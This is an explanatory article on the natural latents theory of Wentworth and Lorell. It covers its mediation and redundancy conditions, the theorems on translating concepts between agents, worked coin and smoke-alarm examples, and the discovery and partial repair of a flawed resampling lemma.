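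Jenner replied that Wentworth's explanation was surprising, because the posts had suggested that much of the theoretical work was done. Jenner expected most of that work to be turning the ideas into theorems about finite systems. Wentworth answered that Jenner's instincts might be better than his own.

### Was the theory 80% finished?

The posts had given that impression because Wentworth largely shared it. In 2022, while describing the measuring tool he hoped to build, he wrote that "the core theory of natural abstractions is now 80% nailed down". He thought the remaining work was mostly putting it into practice. This roughly fitted his private schedule. According to *The Plan − 2022 Update* (2022), he had guessed that his whole alignment plan would take about eight years, with three for the core concepts and five to get from theory to practice.

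When a reader asked which posts they would need to read to understand the 80%, Wentworth named the telephone theorem, resampling and the maximum-entropy arguments for the mathematics.

| Part of the theory | What it was supposed to provide | Where it stood after the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone theorem | The information that travels far | Proved, but with no limit on its size and no method for finding it |
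| Resampling | One summary for every sequence of blankets | Proof sketches only, one of them wrong |
| Maximum entropy | A compact description of the details, given the summary | No valid proof, and Wentworth thought it 80% likely to be false |

By the standard of proof, then, one of the three parts was in good shape. Within about eighteen months he and Lorell had adopted new definitions, so the parts were not "nailed down" even in the looser sense that he had found the right concepts and only the details were missing. In *The Plan − 2025 Update* he wrote that one could reasonably call natural latents, which did not exist in 2022, "the only rigorous foothold on the core problem to date" and the first core mathematical piece of the future theory. He still counts the telephone theorem among the results nailed down to some extent. But he lists as unsolved how to sample a system's low-level details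 given its high-level summary, which is much of what the maximum-entropy form was meant to make easy.

Wentworth told Soares that his own estimate of how widely his mathematics applied had peaked around the time they talked. He thought this partly explained why they saw the work so differently, but doubted that it was the full explanation.

### The missing account of learning

The same reader had pointed out that nothing showed abstraction, as Wentworth defined it, to be a crucial ingredient of learning. None of the three parts was meant to show this. The reader wanted a proof that a learner can pick up models built from such abstractions with a reasonable amount of data, but can't if any essential part of the definition is dropped. Wentworth thought this was the wrong question, because a concept can be easy to learn without many kinds of mind converging on it. He wanted to know whether a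 wide variety of minds would find his abstractions useful, and agreed that nobody had definitively answered that. The reader then asked whether that question could be stated rigorously.

Vanessa Kosoy, who leads a group working on a learning-theoretic approach to alignment, later made a similar point about the whole agenda. She argued that if the claim is that all minds *learn* the same abstractions, one has to study which abstractions a mind can learn and how much data and computation that takes. She also raised a version of the encoding objection that applies to learners. Two agents may come to believe in the same world while the internal structure of their beliefs remains different, and she thought that believing in the same world was not enough for natural abstractions.

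Whether a learner finds a natural latent can depend on how it learns. Suppose two chunks of data each contain 100 random bits, linked by one hidden rule. In 50 particular positions of the first chunk and 50 of the second, the number of ones is either odd in both or even in both. Whether it is odd or even is a perfect natural latent, since either chunk determines it and the chunks are independent once it is known. A program that solves linear equations could discover the rule from a few hundred examples. A neural network trained by gradient descent, which improves the network in small steps, would in practice never find it. A reader commenting on *The Plan − 2025 Update* used hidden odd-or-even rules of this kind to argue that theories of learning must take small-step methods into account. The natural latent theorems apply only to agents that already make the same predictions, which these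 two programs never would, so the example does not contradict them.

When LessWrong reassessed its posts from 2023, Jenner stood by the review's criticisms but regretted not conveying the main disagreement more sharply, since he still found Wentworth's writing "wildly more optimistic" than his own view. He also thought people now discussed natural abstractions much less. Wentworth was writing less about them and no longer mentoring junior researchers in the training programme where many had encountered his ideas, and people had become more excited about newer directions. Jenner said some people might also have become more pessimistic without saying so.

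One reader, who had followed the work closely until the summer of 2024, replied to the 2025 update. He thought Wentworth went straight from a few examples to a general theory, which lumped together things as different as a particular tree and the concept of a tree. He suggested studying particular words in detail first. Wentworth and Lorell describe their search for the next foothold as "wide open, very exploratory".

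## What do the natural latent theorems prove?

Jenner had asked for theorems about finite systems, and from late 2023 Wentworth and Lorell had some. These theorems apply to as few as two observables and give every error in bits. A latent is natural if it satisfies two conditions, mediation and redundancy. The central theorem connects any latent that satisfies mediation to any latent that satisfies redundancy.

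### Two conditions, measured in bits

A latent Λ mediates between the observables X₁, …, Xₙ if they are independent for anyone who knows Λ. Wentworth and Lorell measure departures from this with a KL divergence between the true distribution and the one that independence would give:

D( P(Λ, X₁, …, Xₙ) ‖ P(Λ) P(X₁|Λ) × … × P(Xₙ|Λ) ) ≤ ε_med.

With two observables, the left-hand side is I(X₁;X₂|Λ), the information that X₁ and X₂ still share given Λ. For the two clerks who independently record a coin toss and err 10% of the time, the coin mediates perfectly, so its error is zero. A latent that carries no information has an error of 0.32 bits, which is all the information the two records share.

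Redundancy, in its current form, means that each observable alone nearly determines the latent:

H(Λ|Xᵢ) ≤ ε_red for every i.

The coin does badly here because one record leaves 0.47 bits of the toss's original 1 bit of uncertainty. The temperature of a gas, to the nearest degree, does much better, since a visible chunk of the gas contains enough molecules to determine it almost perfectly.

When the conditional entropy H(Λ|Xᵢ) is small, Λ can be guessed reliably from Xᵢ. By a standard inequality, a guess of the most likely value of Λ given Xᵢ is wrong with probability at most half of H(Λ|Xᵢ) in bits, so a conditional entropy of 0.1 bits means a wrong guess at most 5% of the time. The reverse doesn't hold, because a latent with an enormous number of possible values can have a large conditional entropy even when the best guess is nearly always right.

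A mediator must contain everything that links the observables, so a complete copy of them always qualifies. Redundancy instead limits a latent to what each observable reveals by itself, a condition that a constant always meets. A natural latent must satisfy both conditions, and many distributions have no latent that does.

### How redundancy became stricter

The mediation condition has stayed the same since natural latents first appeared, while the redundancy condition has become stricter twice. We can compare the versions using a coin that is flipped 1,000 times. Before the flips, its bias is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. The latent is the coin's exact bias.

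- Late 2023: dropping any one observable loses almost no information about the latent, or I(Λ; Xᵢ | all the others) ≤ ε. If every flip is an observable, the error is about 0.0007 bits, because one more flip adds next to nothing to the other 999.
- 2024, the stochastic version: each observable says about as much about the latent as all of them together, or I(Λ; all the others | Xᵢ) ≤ ε. With single flips, the error is now about 4.1 bits. With two batches of 500 flips, it is about 0.5 bits.
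- 2024, the deterministic version: each observable nearly fixes the latent, or H(Λ|Xᵢ) ≤ ε. The error is infinite, because a bias has infinitely many digits and no batch of flips can determine them all.

The deterministic condition implies the stochastic one, which in turn implies the original. With only two observables, the original and stochastic conditions are identical, because "all but one" then means a single observable.

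Wentworth and Lorell did not move steadily from one version to the next. In a March 2025 draft of their paper, they still used the condition from 2023, and illustrated it with a picture of a bicycle whose colour is clear even when any one pixel is hidden. In September they kept the bicycle but switched to the deterministic condition, which requires the colour to be clear from each small patch alone. This condition is much stronger, and it fails for a patch that shows only a tyre.

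The deterministic condition also rules out irrelevant noise. If we attach the result of an unrelated coin toss to a natural latent, the enlarged latent still meets the stochastic condition, because the toss is independent of the observables. But nobody can work out the toss from an observable, so it adds a full bit to the deterministic error.

A stochastic natural latent can be more detailed than a deterministic one, as well as noisier. A reader of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, a post from August 2025, suggested the example of a foggy mirror and goose pimples, both of which depend on the temperature of a room. Once the temperature is known, the mirror gives no information about the skin, and once the state of the mirror is known, the skin adds almost no information about the temperature. The temperature is therefore a stochastic natural latent,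 even though neither observation reveals its exact value. The example works only if the mirror fogs and the goose pimples appear over nearly the same range of temperatures. The deterministic latent would be coarser, with one value for temperatures at which the mirror fogs and another for the rest. Lorell's *Redux* (2026) gave a computer-checked proof that settled the open question of whether a deterministic latent exists whenever a stochastic one does.

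### Any mediator determines any redundant latent

Theorem 1 of the September 2025 paper concerns two latents, which may come from different models. Suppose Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂ to within ε_med, and each of X₁ and X₂ determines Λ′ to within ε_red. Then

H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

When the errors are zero, anyone who knows Λ can work out Λ′. The 2024 post *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* compares Λ to a pipe between X₁ and X₂. If the pipe is the only connection, any information present at both ends must have gone through it.

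The proof for two observables uses only basic facts about entropy.

1. Split the uncertainty about Λ′ into the part that X₁ would remove and the part that would remain: H(Λ′|Λ) = I(Λ′;X₁|Λ) + H(Λ′|Λ,X₁). Extra knowledge never increases uncertainty on average, so the last term is at most H(Λ′|X₁), which is at most ε_red.

2. To bound the other term, add X₂ to Λ′. The pair says at least as much about X₁ as Λ′ does alone: I(Λ′;X₁|Λ) ≤ I(Λ′,X₂;X₁|Λ).

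3. Count the contribution of X₂ first and then whatever Λ′ adds: I(Λ′,X₂;X₁|Λ) = I(X₂;X₁|Λ) + I(Λ′;X₁|Λ,X₂). The first term on the right is the mediation error, which is at most ε_med.

4. X₁ cannot reveal more about Λ′ than is still unknown, so I(Λ′;X₁|Λ,X₂) ≤ H(Λ′|Λ,X₂) ≤ H(Λ′|X₂) ≤ ε_red.

5. Add the three errors.

Wentworth and Lorell prove the same bound with diagrams. They start with a Bayes net in which arrows run from Λ to X₁ and X₂, which is the mediation condition. They then attach one copy of Λ′ to X₁ and another to X₂. By their Dangly Bit Lemma, attaching a copy of a variable Y to a variable X adds at most H(Y|X) to the diagram's error, so the two copies together add at most 2ε_red. Deleting X₁ and X₂ leaves two copies of Λ′ connected only through Λ. Since the copies are always equal, Λ must determine their common value.

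If there are more than two observables, any two that meet the conditions will do, and the rest play no part in the bound.

The theorem also assumes nothing about how the two latents are related. The mediation error depends only on the joint distribution of Λ and the observables, and the redundancy errors depend only on the joint distribution of Λ′ and the observables. This matters because two agents with separate models have no shared account of how their latents vary together. The March 2025 draft needed the additional assumption that the two latents are independent given the observables.

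For example, let X₁ and X₂ be two unrelated coin tosses. One agent's latent is a third toss, and the other's records whether the third toss matches X₁. Each latent alone gives no information about either observable, so both satisfy mediation and the older forms of redundancy. But the two latents together determine X₁, so the second can contribute information that the first lacks. Alice, the agent who wants the guarantee, could always make the extra assumption hold by redrawing her latent from its distribution given the observables, with fresh randomness. The deterministic condition excludes both latents because neither observable determines either latent.

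The March draft also had a weaker conclusion. It showed that one agent's latent contains all the information about the observables that the other agent's does, but not that anyone could recover the other latent itself, which might include noise.

### Two batches of coin flips

The paper's numerical example again uses a coin of unknown bias, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Carol flips it 1,000 times and takes the median, which is the side that came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. X₁ and X₂ are the two batches, Λ is the exact bias, and Λ′ is the median of the first batch.

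The flips are independent given the bias, so the mediation error is zero. The first batch determines its own median, so its redundancy error is also zero. The second batch usually has the same median as the first, but not always. Wentworth and Lorell calculated the remaining uncertainty as 0.058 bits by summing over all 1,001² combinations of head counts in the two batches.

A rough calculation gives nearly the same number. The medians are likely to differ only if the coin is almost fair. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about ±0.03, so the medians are in doubt for about 6% of the possible biases. In that range the median has roughly 1 bit of uncertainty, which averages to about 0.06 bits over all biases.

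Using 0.058 bits for both redundancy errors, the theorem gives

H(median|bias) ≤ 0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits.

The paper leaves a better bound as an exercise. One of the two redundancy errors is zero here, so keeping them separate gives a bound of 0.058 bits. The true value is about 0.041 bits, so the simple bound is about three times too high, which is fairly good for an inequality that uses almost nothing about the system. Someone who knows the bias and guesses the more likely side gets the median wrong only about 1.3% of the time.

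Neither latent in this example is natural. The exact bias isn't redundant, and the median doesn't mediate, since two batches with the same median still have much in common. Theorem 1 still applies because each latent has to meet only one condition.

### Smallest, largest and unique

Now suppose a single latent Λ satisfies both conditions. Theorem 1 then has three consequences.

Λ is the smallest mediator. Let Λ″ be any other latent that mediates between the observables, with mediation error ε_med″. Since Λ is redundant, Theorem 1 gives H(Λ|Λ″) ≤ ε_med″ + 2ε_red, so every other mediator determines Λ to within these errors. Wentworth had made this property part of the definition of a minimal latent, but here it follows from conditions that one can check without comparing Λ to every alternative.

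Λ is also the largest redundant latent. If each observable determines another latent Λ′ with redundancy error ε_red′, then H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red′. For a gas in a fixed container, one can tell from either of two chunks whether the temperature is above 50°C, and the answer is a function of the temperature.

Finally, natural latents are unique up to translation. If Λ and Λ′ are both natural, each determines the other, which isn't guaranteed if either is unnatural. Their values may be labeled differently, as temperatures are in Celsius and Fahrenheit, but they make the same distinctions. If the naturality conditions hold only approximately, each latent leaves only a few bits of uncertainty about the other.

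Wentworth and Lorell suggest, only as an intuition, that these properties may explain why different minds converge on the same concepts. A system has a reason to keep only the smallest mediator if it has to predict one observable from another through a narrow channel. Systems that must not rely on any single input have a reason to track information that every input reveals.

### What Alice can guarantee

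Theorem 2 applies all this to the translation problem. Alice and Bob each have a model of the same two observables, with latents Λᴬ and Λᴮ. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- Their predictions agree: P(X₁, X₂) is the same in both models.
- Both latents mediate: X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λᴬ in Alice's model, and given Λᴮ in Bob's.

According to the theorem, Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob has, if and only if her latent is natural.

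One direction is the minimality result. Bob's latent is a mediator, and every mediator determines a natural latent.

For the other direction, Bob can choose X₁ as his latent. This choice is allowed because X₁ is fixed once it is given, and so is independent of X₂. Alice's guarantee has to cover this case, so X₁ must determine her latent. Bob could also choose X₂, so X₂ must determine it too. These two requirements are the redundancy condition, and Alice's latent already mediates by assumption.

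Without that assumption, Alice's latent could be a constant. A constant is a function of anything Bob might have, so the guarantee would hold perfectly for a concept with no content.

The approximate version is almost as tight. If Bob's latent mediates exactly, it leaves at most 2ε_red bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent. Conversely, if Alice can guarantee that every exact mediator leaves at most δ bits of uncertainty about her latent, her redundancy errors are at most δ.

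The choice of two observables matters for this result. In the March 2025 draft, Bob's latent had to make all the observables independent, however many there were. With three or more, a copy of X₁ alone would not normally do that, but a copy of all but one would. The same argument therefore showed only that Alice's latent must survive the loss of any one observable. The September theorem requires agreement and mediation for only two observables, which gives Bob more freedom and makes the stricter condition necessary.

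The argument depends on letting Bob make perverse choices, such as explaining the relationship between two clerks' records by calling the first record the underlying cause. Few agents would do this. If Alice and Bob both use the coin as their latent, they can translate perfectly, although the coin is far from natural. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge this when they describe their conditions as the most general ones "absent further constraints". Showing that real agents prefer certain kinds of latent might make it possible to guarantee translation for many more concepts.

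The guarantee holds for every possible Bob, and Alice can check its conditions without access to his model, because mediation and redundancy for Λᴬ involve only her own. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use this to learn which of their concepts will survive a change of theory. If an old theory correctly predicts two parts of the world, and a new theory explains everything that connects those parts, then the old theory's natural latents are functions of the new theory's latents. Their example is Newtonian gravity, which general relativity reproduces in the appropriate limit. The theorem doesn't strictly cover this example, because the two theories make slightly different predictions and the guarantee can fail when agreement is only approximate.

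### Dice, batches and rounding

Wentworth and Lorell also give the example of a die of unknown bias, rolled 1,000 times. They say the bias is an approximate natural latent over the rolls, since any 999 of them give nearly the same estimate of it, but that the error bound is poor because it grows with the number of observables. They recommend treating the first 500 rolls as one observable and the second 500 as another.

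This paragraph of the paper dates from the March draft, and both the 999 rolls and the growing bound belong to the older condition. Under the September definition, grouping matters for the more basic reason that no single roll comes close to determining the bias, so separate rolls have almost no redundancy. If every possible bias is equally likely beforehand, one roll carries only about 0.49 bits of information about it. A group of 500 rolls determines the bias fairly well, and the bound for two observables then applies.

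Grouping also helped under the older condition, but less than the paper suggests. One can write the older bound as a sum over observables, each contributing its own redundancy error plus a mediation error. If a latent leaves 0.01 bits of dependence among the rolls, the bound may count this 1,000 times for separate rolls, totaling 10 bits, but only twice for two halves. Grouping does not reduce the redundancy errors. For the exact bias of a six-sided die, they total about 3.6 bits over 1,000 separate rolls and 5 bits over two halves, because someone who had seen one half would still learn a good deal about the bias from the other.

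Grouping does not solve the problem of infinitely many digits, so *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* takes a die's bias only "to reasonable precision". Coarse rounding makes the latent easy to recover but leaves the batches dependent, and fine rounding does the reverse. The table shows this trade-off when Alice divides the possible biases of Carol's coin into equal intervals and uses the interval containing the bias as her latent. The last column is the uncertainty that Theorem 1 allows if Bob's latent has the same errors as hers.

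| Flips per batch | Intervals | Size of the latent | Redundancy error | Mediation error | Bound on uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0 bits | 0 bits | 3.88 bits | 3.88 bits |
| 1,000 | 2 | 1 bit | 0.04 bits | 2.93 bits | 3.02 bits |
| 1,000 | 4 | 2 bits | 0.11 bits | 2.03 bits | 2.25 bits |
| 1,000 | 10 | 3.3 bits | 0.31 bits | 0.96 bits | 1.59 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 316 | 8.3 bits | 0.32 bits | 0.98 bits | 1.62 bits |

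With two or four intervals, the bound is larger than the total information in Alice's latent, so it guarantees nothing. With ten intervals, Bob's latent must contain at least half of that information. If Bob's latent mediates exactly, as the true bias would, the bound falls to 0.63 bits.

More flips do not shrink the total error in bits to zero. With a million flips per batch, Alice can use 316 intervals instead of 10, but the errors hardly change, because there is always a last digit that differs between the two batches. The bound does become a smaller proportion of the total, at 1.6 bits out of 8.3. So the bias of a coin is a good natural latent in the sense that most of its digits are safe to translate. The remaining error is less of a problem for concepts with a few sharply separated values, such as whether an animal is a cat or a dog, where more evidence can make the redundancy error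 arbitrarily small.

### What the guarantee takes for granted

The theorems describe natural latents where they exist, but Wentworth and Lorell say that a given distribution may have none, even approximately. Trivial candidates always exist. As Harwood explains in *Alfred Harwood's Shortform*, copying one observable gives a latent with only one nonzero error, H(X₁|X₂) or H(X₂|X₁), and a constant gives a latent whose only error is I(X₁;X₂). The total error of the best latent is therefore at most the smallest of these three numbers. For the clerks, the constant has a total error of 0.32 bits and the coin 0.94 bits. By this measure the constant, which carries no information, is a better latent than the coin, which is the true cause of both records. No function of the two records has a lower total error than the constant.

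Anyone claiming that a natural latent exists therefore has to show that its error is small compared with these trivial alternatives. For Carol's coin, using ten intervals reduces the total error from 3.88 bits to 1.59. The theorems don't show that trees, cars or human values would do as well.

The theorem also requires Alice and Bob to divide the world into the same two observables, which is how it avoids the reviewers' objection about the choice of variables. Alice and Bob must make the same predictions about these observables, but they may disagree about everything else. For example, Alice might know far more than Bob about the rest of the universe.

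Bob's latent has to mediate, which rules out agents who notice only part of what connects the observables. If Bob knows only whether Carol's coin favours heads or tails, his mediation error is 2.93 bits. All of that error is added to the bound in Theorem 1, so Alice has no guarantee that he shares her finer estimate. But an observer with no concept of bias can satisfy the condition by keeping a tally of heads in the first batch, because the order of those flips gives no further information about the second batch. Bob's latent can therefore determine Alice's even if he has no concept resembling hers.

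The result is hard to use because Λᴮ may stand for all of Bob's latents taken together. In the gas example, Bob's latent could be the complete history of every molecule between the two chunks. If that history mediates, then the temperature is a function of it, but Bob may have no single internal variable that corresponds to temperature. Someone would have to find the right function of a huge number of variables to recover the temperature.

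The theorem proves that such a function exists but gives no practical way to find or compute it. The reviewers' objection about scrambled encodings applies even if Bob's latent is natural too. Wentworth and Lorell claim translatability only "in principle", and write that agents who want to communicate must still do the hard work of figuring out which words refer to which natural latents.

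## Which natural latent results have failed or been repaired?

Theorem 2 assumes that Alice and Bob make exactly the same predictions, which no two real agents do. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (Wentworth, 2024) gives an example in which two agents make nearly the same predictions but can't translate each other's concepts, even approximately. In August 2025, Wentworth and Lorell announced a theorem linking the two main versions of the definition of a natural latent. Its proof was found to be wrong within two months, and there was no correct proof until August 2026.

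### Agents who almost agree

Suppose Alice and Bob are watching a channel that carries messages of a million random bits. X₁ is the message that goes in, and X₂ is what comes out. X₂ is identical to X₁ if the channel works, and is a million unrelated random bits if it is broken. Alice is almost certain that it works and Bob is almost certain that it is broken, but each assigns a probability of 1/2⁵⁰, about one in a quadrillion, to the other being right.

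When the output matches the input, Alice gave that outcome about 2⁵⁰ times the probability Bob did. When it doesn't match, the ratio is reversed. The KL divergence between their predictions is therefore about 50 bits in each direction, which is very small compared with the two million bits they are predicting.

Alice can use the message X₁ as her latent. It mediates perfectly, and the input determines it. The output fails to determine it only if the channel is broken, so the error is about 1,000,000/2⁵⁰, or a billionth of a bit. Bob can use a constant. Its only error is in mediation, also about a billionth of a bit, because Bob thinks the input and output are almost certainly unrelated. Both latents are very nearly natural, but Alice's contains a million bits and Bob's contains none.

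One reader doubted that this was a defect, because fifty bits is a lot of evidence and a short experimental result can rightly change how a scientist divides up a whole system. But the example doesn't need such a large disagreement. Suppose Alice thinks the channel has a 1% chance of working, while Bob still puts the chance at 1/2⁵⁰. The divergence between their predictions is then only 0.42 bits in one direction and 0.01 in the other. Alice can take as her latent "the message if it got through, and otherwise a blank". This latent carries 10,000 bits on average, and each observable leaves only 0.08 bits of uncertainty about it. Bob's constant is still natural for him and still gives him no information about hers.

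Alice's new latent also suggests a partial remedy. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural*, a post from August 2024, concerns several distributions over the same observables, mixed in adjustable proportions. If a latent remains approximately natural when the proportions change, then it is approximately natural under each distribution separately. Wentworth and Lorell wanted to use the theorem to explain what makes the redness of a marker the same property as the redness of a car. One illustration in the post is an average of several models of stock prices. The latent is market conditions, and it fails the test if one of the models returns random numbers.

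In the channel example, neither the message nor the constant passes. If the channel is equally likely to work or fail, each has an error of about 500,000 bits. "The message if it got through" does pass, because each observable leaves at most one bit of uncertainty about it, however likely the channel is to work. Alice and Bob could both use this latent, and it would be natural for each of them.

This doesn't restore the guarantee in Theorem 2, which covers any latent Bob might have. He has no reason to give up his constant unless he cares about robustness, and Alice can't tell from her own model whether he does.

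Robustness is easier to justify for an idealized agent called a Solomonoff inductor, which mixes the predictions of all computable hypotheses and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Two inductors that use different programming languages consider the same hypotheses, and their weights differ by at most a fixed factor, which depends on the length of a program that translates between the languages. A 50-bit translator allows a factor of 2⁵⁰, the size of the original disagreement about the channel. Any latent that stays natural under all such changes of weight is natural for both inductors.

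### From stochastic to deterministic

The August 2025 theorem linked stochastic and deterministic natural latents. A stochastic latent has redundancy errors I(Λ;X₁|X₂) and I(Λ;X₂|X₁), and a deterministic latent has redundancy errors H(Λ|X₁) and H(Λ|X₂).

Wentworth and Lorell preferred the deterministic version because it would let them avoid the noise and the independence assumption in their March 2025 draft. But Bayesian models contain many latents that no observation completely determines, such as the exact bias of a coin, so the deterministic version seemed to exclude much of what they wanted to explain. They conjectured that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one that is nearly as good also exists, so nothing would be lost by using the deterministic version.

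The conjecture, if true, would also be useful in practice. One can fairly easily search a data set for stochastic natural latents by looking for three variables each of which mediates between the other two. The conjecture implies that for every such triple, there is a quantity that each of the three variables nearly determines.

When the errors are zero, the proof is short. The joint probabilities of X₁ and X₂ form a table with a row for each value of X₁ and a column for each value of X₂. An exact natural latent exists only if the rows and columns can be sorted so that the table splits into separate blocks, with X₁ and X₂ independent inside each block. The block's label is then a deterministic natural latent, and any stochastic natural latent consists of the same label, possibly with irrelevant noise.

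Small errors make the boundaries between blocks unclear, so one has to compromise, as Alice does when she rounds the bias of Carol's coin. The conjecture is true only if every distribution has a compromise that works.

On 21 April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof that bounded the deterministic errors at two or three times the stochastic ones, though they might accept a larger factor. The bound had to hold for errors of any size. Nobody claimed the prize. Wentworth and Lorell spent most of the next four months on the problem, and on 22 August they posted a proof with a factor of nine.

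### The resampling lemma

The proof relied on a lemma that Wentworth and Lorell had published a day earlier in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025). They start with a latent Λ that has stochastic redundancy errors of at most ε, and replace it with a latent Λ′ drawn at random from the distribution of Λ given X₂. Since Λ′ comes from X₂ alone, X₁ adds nothing to what X₂ reveals about it, so one of the two errors is exactly zero. According to the lemma, the other error is at most 9ε.

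The argument had three steps:

1. Dilute the latent. With probability p keep its value, and otherwise replace it with a blank. This multiplies every error by p. If the lemma failed for some latent, it would therefore also fail for latents with errors as small as one likes, so it seemed enough to prove it for tiny errors.
2. For tiny errors, replace the KL divergence with an approximation. Squared Hellinger distance is the sum of (√P − √Q)² over all outcomes, and when P and Q are close, the KL divergence in natural units is about twice that.
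3. Use ordinary geometry. Hellinger distance obeys the triangle inequality, so a journey in three legs covers at most the sum of their lengths. Each leg here is at most √(ε/2), which makes the whole journey at most 3√(ε/2). Squaring and doubling gives 9ε.

*(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* used the lemma twice in its main proof. After the redraw, X₁ and Λ′ each depend on X₂ and are otherwise unrelated, so their roles are interchangeable. The lemma therefore limits the mediation error to 9ε as well.

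Wentworth and Lorell then improved the latent until it was Pareto optimal, meaning that no change could reduce one error without increasing another. They set the derivatives of the errors to zero and found, to their surprise, that whenever two values of the optimal latent can occur with the same value of X₂, they imply the same distribution for X₁. Merging such values doesn't increase any error. Once they are all merged, no two values of the latent share a value of X₂, so X₂ determines the latent completely.

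They called this "a big and very welcome surprise" and expected the theorem to underlie nearly all their later work on natural latents. But the optimization has to start from a latent with one error already at zero and the others bounded, and only the lemma supplied such a latent.

### Two smoke alarms

Jeremy Gillen had commented soon after the lemma appeared that the dilution step felt "like magic" and that he was suspicious of it because he didn't understand it intuitively. He and Alfred Harwood had planned to try for the bounty, but when the proof appeared they decided to work through it and improve the factor of nine instead. They found the flaw after about twenty hours, as they recount in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026), and reported it in October 2025.

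The mistake is in combining the first two steps. The approximation in step 2 requires the ratio of P to Q to be close to 1 for every outcome. Dilution makes the KL divergence small without bringing that ratio any closer to 1. Suppose an outcome has probability z under P and z/100 under Q, and P and Q are nearly equal elsewhere. The true divergence is then about 2.2 times the approximation, however small z is. If Q gives the outcome a probability ten billion times smaller than P does, the divergence is 11 times the approximation. Dilution multiplies the divergence and the approximation by the same factor, p, so step 1 doesn't make the approximation any more accurate relative to the divergence.

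Wentworth first replied that the flaw might not be fatal because the terms neglected in the approximation shrink to zero, but the terms he had kept shrink at the same rate. He and Lorell had seen similar violations in their own numerical tests and attributed them to rounding error. Gillen had also suspected rounding error and spent a day looking for it in his code. Gillen and Harwood then recalculated the example with high-precision arithmetic. The new error was more than ten times the larger of the original errors, above the promised limit of nine times.

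Raising the factor above nine would not make the lemma true, because Gillen and Harwood, with Lorell's help, found examples in which the ratio grows without limit. Their examples involve probabilities as small as 10⁻⁹¹, but an example with just two smoke alarms shows the same problem.

On any given day, both alarms sound with a small probability m, only the second sounds with the same probability m, and otherwise neither does. X₁ and X₂ record whether the first and second alarms sounded. Λ is a copy of X₁, so X₁ determines it and it mediates perfectly between X₁ and X₂. Given X₂, Λ is uncertain only when the second alarm sounds. This happens with probability 2m, and Λ is then equally likely to take either value, so the total error is 2m bits.

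Next, we redraw the latent given the second alarm. If that alarm sounds, the new latent Λ′ is equally likely to be "sounded" or "silent". Otherwise it is "silent". Someone who knows only that the first alarm was silent thinks the second almost certainly was too, and gives Λ′ = "sounded" a probability of about m/2. Someone who also knows that the second alarm sounded gives it a probability of one half. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between such probabilities, so the error is roughly (m/2)·log₂(1/m) bits.

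| Value of m | Total error before the redraw | Redundancy error after it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 2m bits | 5.2m bits | 2.6 |
| One in a million | 2m bits | 10.2m bits | 5.1 |
| One in a trillion | 2m bits | 20.2m bits | 10.1 |

The ratio exceeds any fixed number if the alarms go off rarely enough. The lemma formally required every combination of events to be possible, but giving the impossible ones a tiny probability hardly changes the figures. Redrawing the latent given the first alarm instead would avoid the problem in this example, but not if a second pair of alarms is added with the roles reversed.

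The mediation error in this example is zero, so the lemma fails even if good mediation is assumed. Wentworth and Lorell's numerical tests had suggested that the factor would be about 1 under that assumption, but their searches evidently never reached such lopsided distributions. Within two days of Gillen and Harwood's report, Wentworth and Lorell put the chance of a fatal flaw in a large part of their theory at over 80%.

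None of this refuted the conjecture. For the alarms, the copy of X₁ is a deterministic latent with the same total error of 2m bits. The lemma fails because redrawing adds noise, and a different proof might avoid redrawing.

### Changing the measure of error

On 31 October 2025 Lorell published a repaired lemma that measures error by Jensen–Shannon divergence instead. To compare P and Q, one first averages them to get M = (P + Q)/2, and then averages the KL divergences of P and Q from M:

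JS(P‖Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M).

No outcome is more than twice as likely under P as under M, so the penalty for a rare event is bounded, and the total divergence can't exceed one bit. For the smoke alarms, the error after the redraw is now a fixed multiple of m, with no logarithm.

The square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence also obeys the triangle inequality exactly, so the geometric argument works for errors of any size and needs no dilution. Write ε₁, ε₂ and ε_med for the original redundancy and mediation errors, and redraw the latent given X₁. The first redundancy error becomes zero, and the others satisfy

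ε₂′ ≤ (2√ε₁ + √ε₂)² and ε_med′ ≤ (2√ε₁ + √ε_med)².

If the original errors all equal ε, both bounds are 9ε, which is the figure Wentworth and Lorell originally wanted. A simpler version limits each new error to five times the sum of the original errors.

The repair did not fix the main proof. The merging argument relies on derivatives of errors measured by KL divergence, and nobody had shown that it also works for Jensen–Shannon divergence. Bounds on Jensen–Shannon divergence can't be converted back into bounds on KL divergence, because the KL divergence can be infinite even when the Jensen–Shannon divergence is a fraction of a bit. Theorems 1 and 2 use entropies, which are tied to KL divergence. Lorell wasn't sure whether to move the whole theory to Jensen–Shannon divergence, and wanted a principled reason to choose one measure over the other.

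He and Wentworth also saved part of the lemma under KL divergence. They changed the original distribution to satisfy one redundancy condition exactly, then the other, and proved that the result differs from the original by at most the sum of the two errors. But the lemma needed this difference to be averaged over the redrawn distribution, and their proof averages it over the original, where the troublesome events may be much rarer.

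### Small steps

Meanwhile, Gillen and Harwood tried to prove or refute the conjecture. For each joint distribution, they searched numerically for the best stochastic latent and the best deterministic latent, then compared their total errors. When both observables were binary, the deterministic total was never more than about 1.82 times the stochastic one. When each observable had three values, the worst ratios clustered around 1.79, after they discarded a few higher ones that came from failures of the search.

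Harwood and Gillen came close to a full proof for two binary observables that are each equally likely to take either value. The best deterministic latent in their tests was either a copy of one observable or a constant. The copy's error, H(X₂|X₁), and the constant's error, I(X₁;X₂), both equal half a bit when the observables disagree about 11% of the time. Stochastic latents have the greatest advantage around this point, because they can be partway between a copy and a constant. The advantage disappears when the observables are only weakly related. Harwood and Gillen showed that the constant is then at least locally the best latent of either kind.

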